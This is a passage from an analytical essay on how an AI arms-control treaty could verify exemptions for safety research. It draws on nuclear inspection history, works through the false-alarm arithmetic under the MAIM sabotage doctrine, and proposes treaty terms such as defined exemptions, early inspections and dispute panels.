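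Negotiators have sometimes found an instrument that reveals only what inspectors need to know. During the talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It proposed instead to monitor one missile factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that inspectors under the treaty also measured neutrons to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside.

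Fujimoto and Benz point out that experts on both sides could independently check such measurements against objective standards, and that nobody can yet measure an AI's potential for harm in the same way. A sensor on a power cable comes fairly close to an objective check on whether a chip is training, but there is no comparable sensor for checking whether an experiment is safety research.

Coe and Vaynman think a neutral body that inspected everything and reported only violations could in principle remove the conflict between reassurance and secrecy. But the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, so any government has reason to worry about who the inspectors really work for.

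Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, are more pessimistic about AI. They compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily outsiders could tell military from civilian uses and how widely each had spread through the armed forces and the economy. A civilian nuclear programme can look much like the start of a weapons programme, but reactors are fairly isolated from everything else a country does, so foreign inspectors can visit them without learning many other secrets. Military and civilian AI are also hard to tell apart, but AI is spreading into almost everything, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. They suggest that states restrict harmful uses of such technologies instead of the technologies themselves, but states could then respond only after the damage, which would be a poor defence against superintelligence.

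Coe and Vaynman's argument is weaker against a limit on training compute, because the limit would apply equally to military and civilian models and inspectors would not need to tell them apart. They mention a similar possibility for the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, if they had been willing to accept the economic cost.

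A safety exemption gives up some of this advantage. If a treaty allows a large training run for safety but forbids the same run for other purposes, inspectors have to distinguish activities that can look identical. An exemption for research below a fixed number of operations is much easier to verify, since inspectors can count chips without judging anyone's intentions. Rivals could probably trust an exemption for small experiments on existing models long before they could trust one for large training runs or automated research.

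### When a flag can lead to sabotage

Most inspections would produce suspicion rather than proof. In a hypothetical case, inspectors examine 100 declared safety projects, 10 of which are secretly doing forbidden work. The inspection flags 6 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 honest projects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Honest | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

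Only 6 of the 15 flagged projects (40%) are cheating. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would hit nine honest projects and still miss four cheating ones.

If deterrence worked, a flag would be even weaker evidence of cheating. If the threat of sabotage reduced cheating from 10% of projects to 2%, the same inspection would flag 1.2 cheating projects and 9.8 honest ones on average, so only about 11% of the flagged projects would be cheating.

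Inspectors could check the flagged projects a second time. In the original example, an independent check of the same quality would raise the share of cheats among the projects that failed both checks from 40% to 80%. But requiring projects to fail both checks would let more cheats through, since only 3.6 of the 10 would do so. The two checks also may not be independent, because an unusual but lawful experiment could look suspicious in both.

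A frightened government might not wait for another check. If there is a 40% chance that a flagged project is cheating, sabotage seems worthwhile when leaving a cheat alone would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as attacking an honest project. If the chance is 11%, leaving a cheat alone would have to do about eight times as much harm. A government that thought its survival was at stake might believe the harm would be that great. The unresolved accusations about nuclear testing have so far led to denials and threats to test, but under MAIM a similar accusation could lead to an attack on a data centre.

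In the example, an honest laboratory has a 10% chance of being sabotaged after each inspection, so it might hide its work or move it underground, which would make it look guilty. Coe and Vaynman assume in their main model that inspectors never accuse the innocent, but they note that agreements are harder to sustain when false alarms are more likely, because a state that obeys the rules may be punished anyway.

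Jason Ross Arnold made a related criticism of MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, for example, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a breakthrough in algorithms. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took far less money and equipment to develop than its American rivals. Arnold added that progress might come too fast for intelligence agencies, that many separate laboratories would be hard to watch, and that spies sent to monitor a rival could steal its methods as well.

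Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early or by mistake, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, since rivals would consider sabotage even without MAIM. MAIM's agreed steps of escalation would let a government start with mild interference and become more aggressive only if the rival carried on. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

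This is a good reply to the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but weaker support for the claim that MAIM would work. Gradual escalation does reduce the harm from a false alarm, because a project can recover from a brief interruption. But it takes time, and the attacker must know when the rival has stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on verification to help eventually, but much of that technology is still experimental. Whether or not MAIM is to blame for the danger, a promise not to sabotage exempt safety research will not protect it if governments cannot tell exempt projects from forbidden ones.

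### Terms that would help

Governments could make the exemption easier to trust by agreeing in advance on several matters that the nuclear test ban left open or put off.

Rivals could define exempt research in writing. The test ban's negotiators left "nuclear explosion" undefined, which made agreement easier in 1996 but now makes it harder to interpret Russia's denials that it has violated the ban. An AI agreement could list permitted experiments, with worked examples and a rule for borderline cases. A project might lose its exemption, for instance, if its method improved a model's scores on agreed tests of general ability by more than a set amount.

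Negotiating such a list could take months or years, while the AI it was meant to restrain kept improving. The list would need regular revision, and each revision would give one side a chance to block the other's research. Precise rules also show a cheat exactly how far it can go, but they are probably still worth having, because safety researchers need to know the limits too.

Visits should start when governments sign the agreement. Under the test ban, visits cannot start until the treaty enters into force, and after thirty years no inspector has made an official one. AI inspectors would especially need early access because methods like Kimpson's depend on trustworthy recordings of normal work. Inspectors who arrived only after an accusation would have nothing reliable to compare with what they found.

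Early visits would expose some secrets before either side knew whether the agreement would last. Companies might have to separate exempt research from their commercial work, perhaps in different buildings with different chips, which would be expensive. Some would refuse inspections if they thought inspectors might pass their methods to competitors. Governments could begin by counting chips and installing cameras and power-cable sensors, which reveal relatively little, and leave access to code until later. Small experiments could then go ahead with some reassurance, but automated research would have to wait.

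The agreement would also need a quick way to settle accusations. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. According to Scher, no state has ever demanded one. The right to do so may deter cheating by itself, or governments may fear making an accusation that an inspection then disproves. An AI agreement could make inspections routine after any serious warning sign, so that asking for one would not be a hostile act.

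The laboratory could switch off the disputed chips while a panel of scientists from both countries and elsewhere examined the evidence. Each government would promise not to sabotage the project during the inquiry. In the invented case above, this would interrupt nine honest projects instead of damaging them permanently. The accuser would have to show the panel some of its intelligence, which might expose a source, and a cheat would have time to destroy evidence. If the chips stayed on, the delay could also help the cheat get ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years. A two-week inquiry would take about 8% of a six-month head start. If progress took only weeks, no panel could work fast enough, and the promise would probably fail.

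Finally, laboratories could share the results of exempt research. A rival that benefited from a project would have less reason to sabotage it, and the rival's scientists could check whether the results were plausible given the chips and time the project used. If 5,000 agents spent six months on alignment and produced very little, inspectors would have reason to ask what else the agents had been doing. Poor results would be only weak evidence of forbidden work, because honest research often fails.

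Sharing would disadvantage the leading country more than its rivals, since it would probably have more to share. Some results, such as a way to remove a model's safeguards, would also be dangerous to publish. Joint reviewers could withhold the most dangerous details, but every omission would weaken the reassurance. The easiest results to share first would be those that help people find faults in a model without making it more capable.
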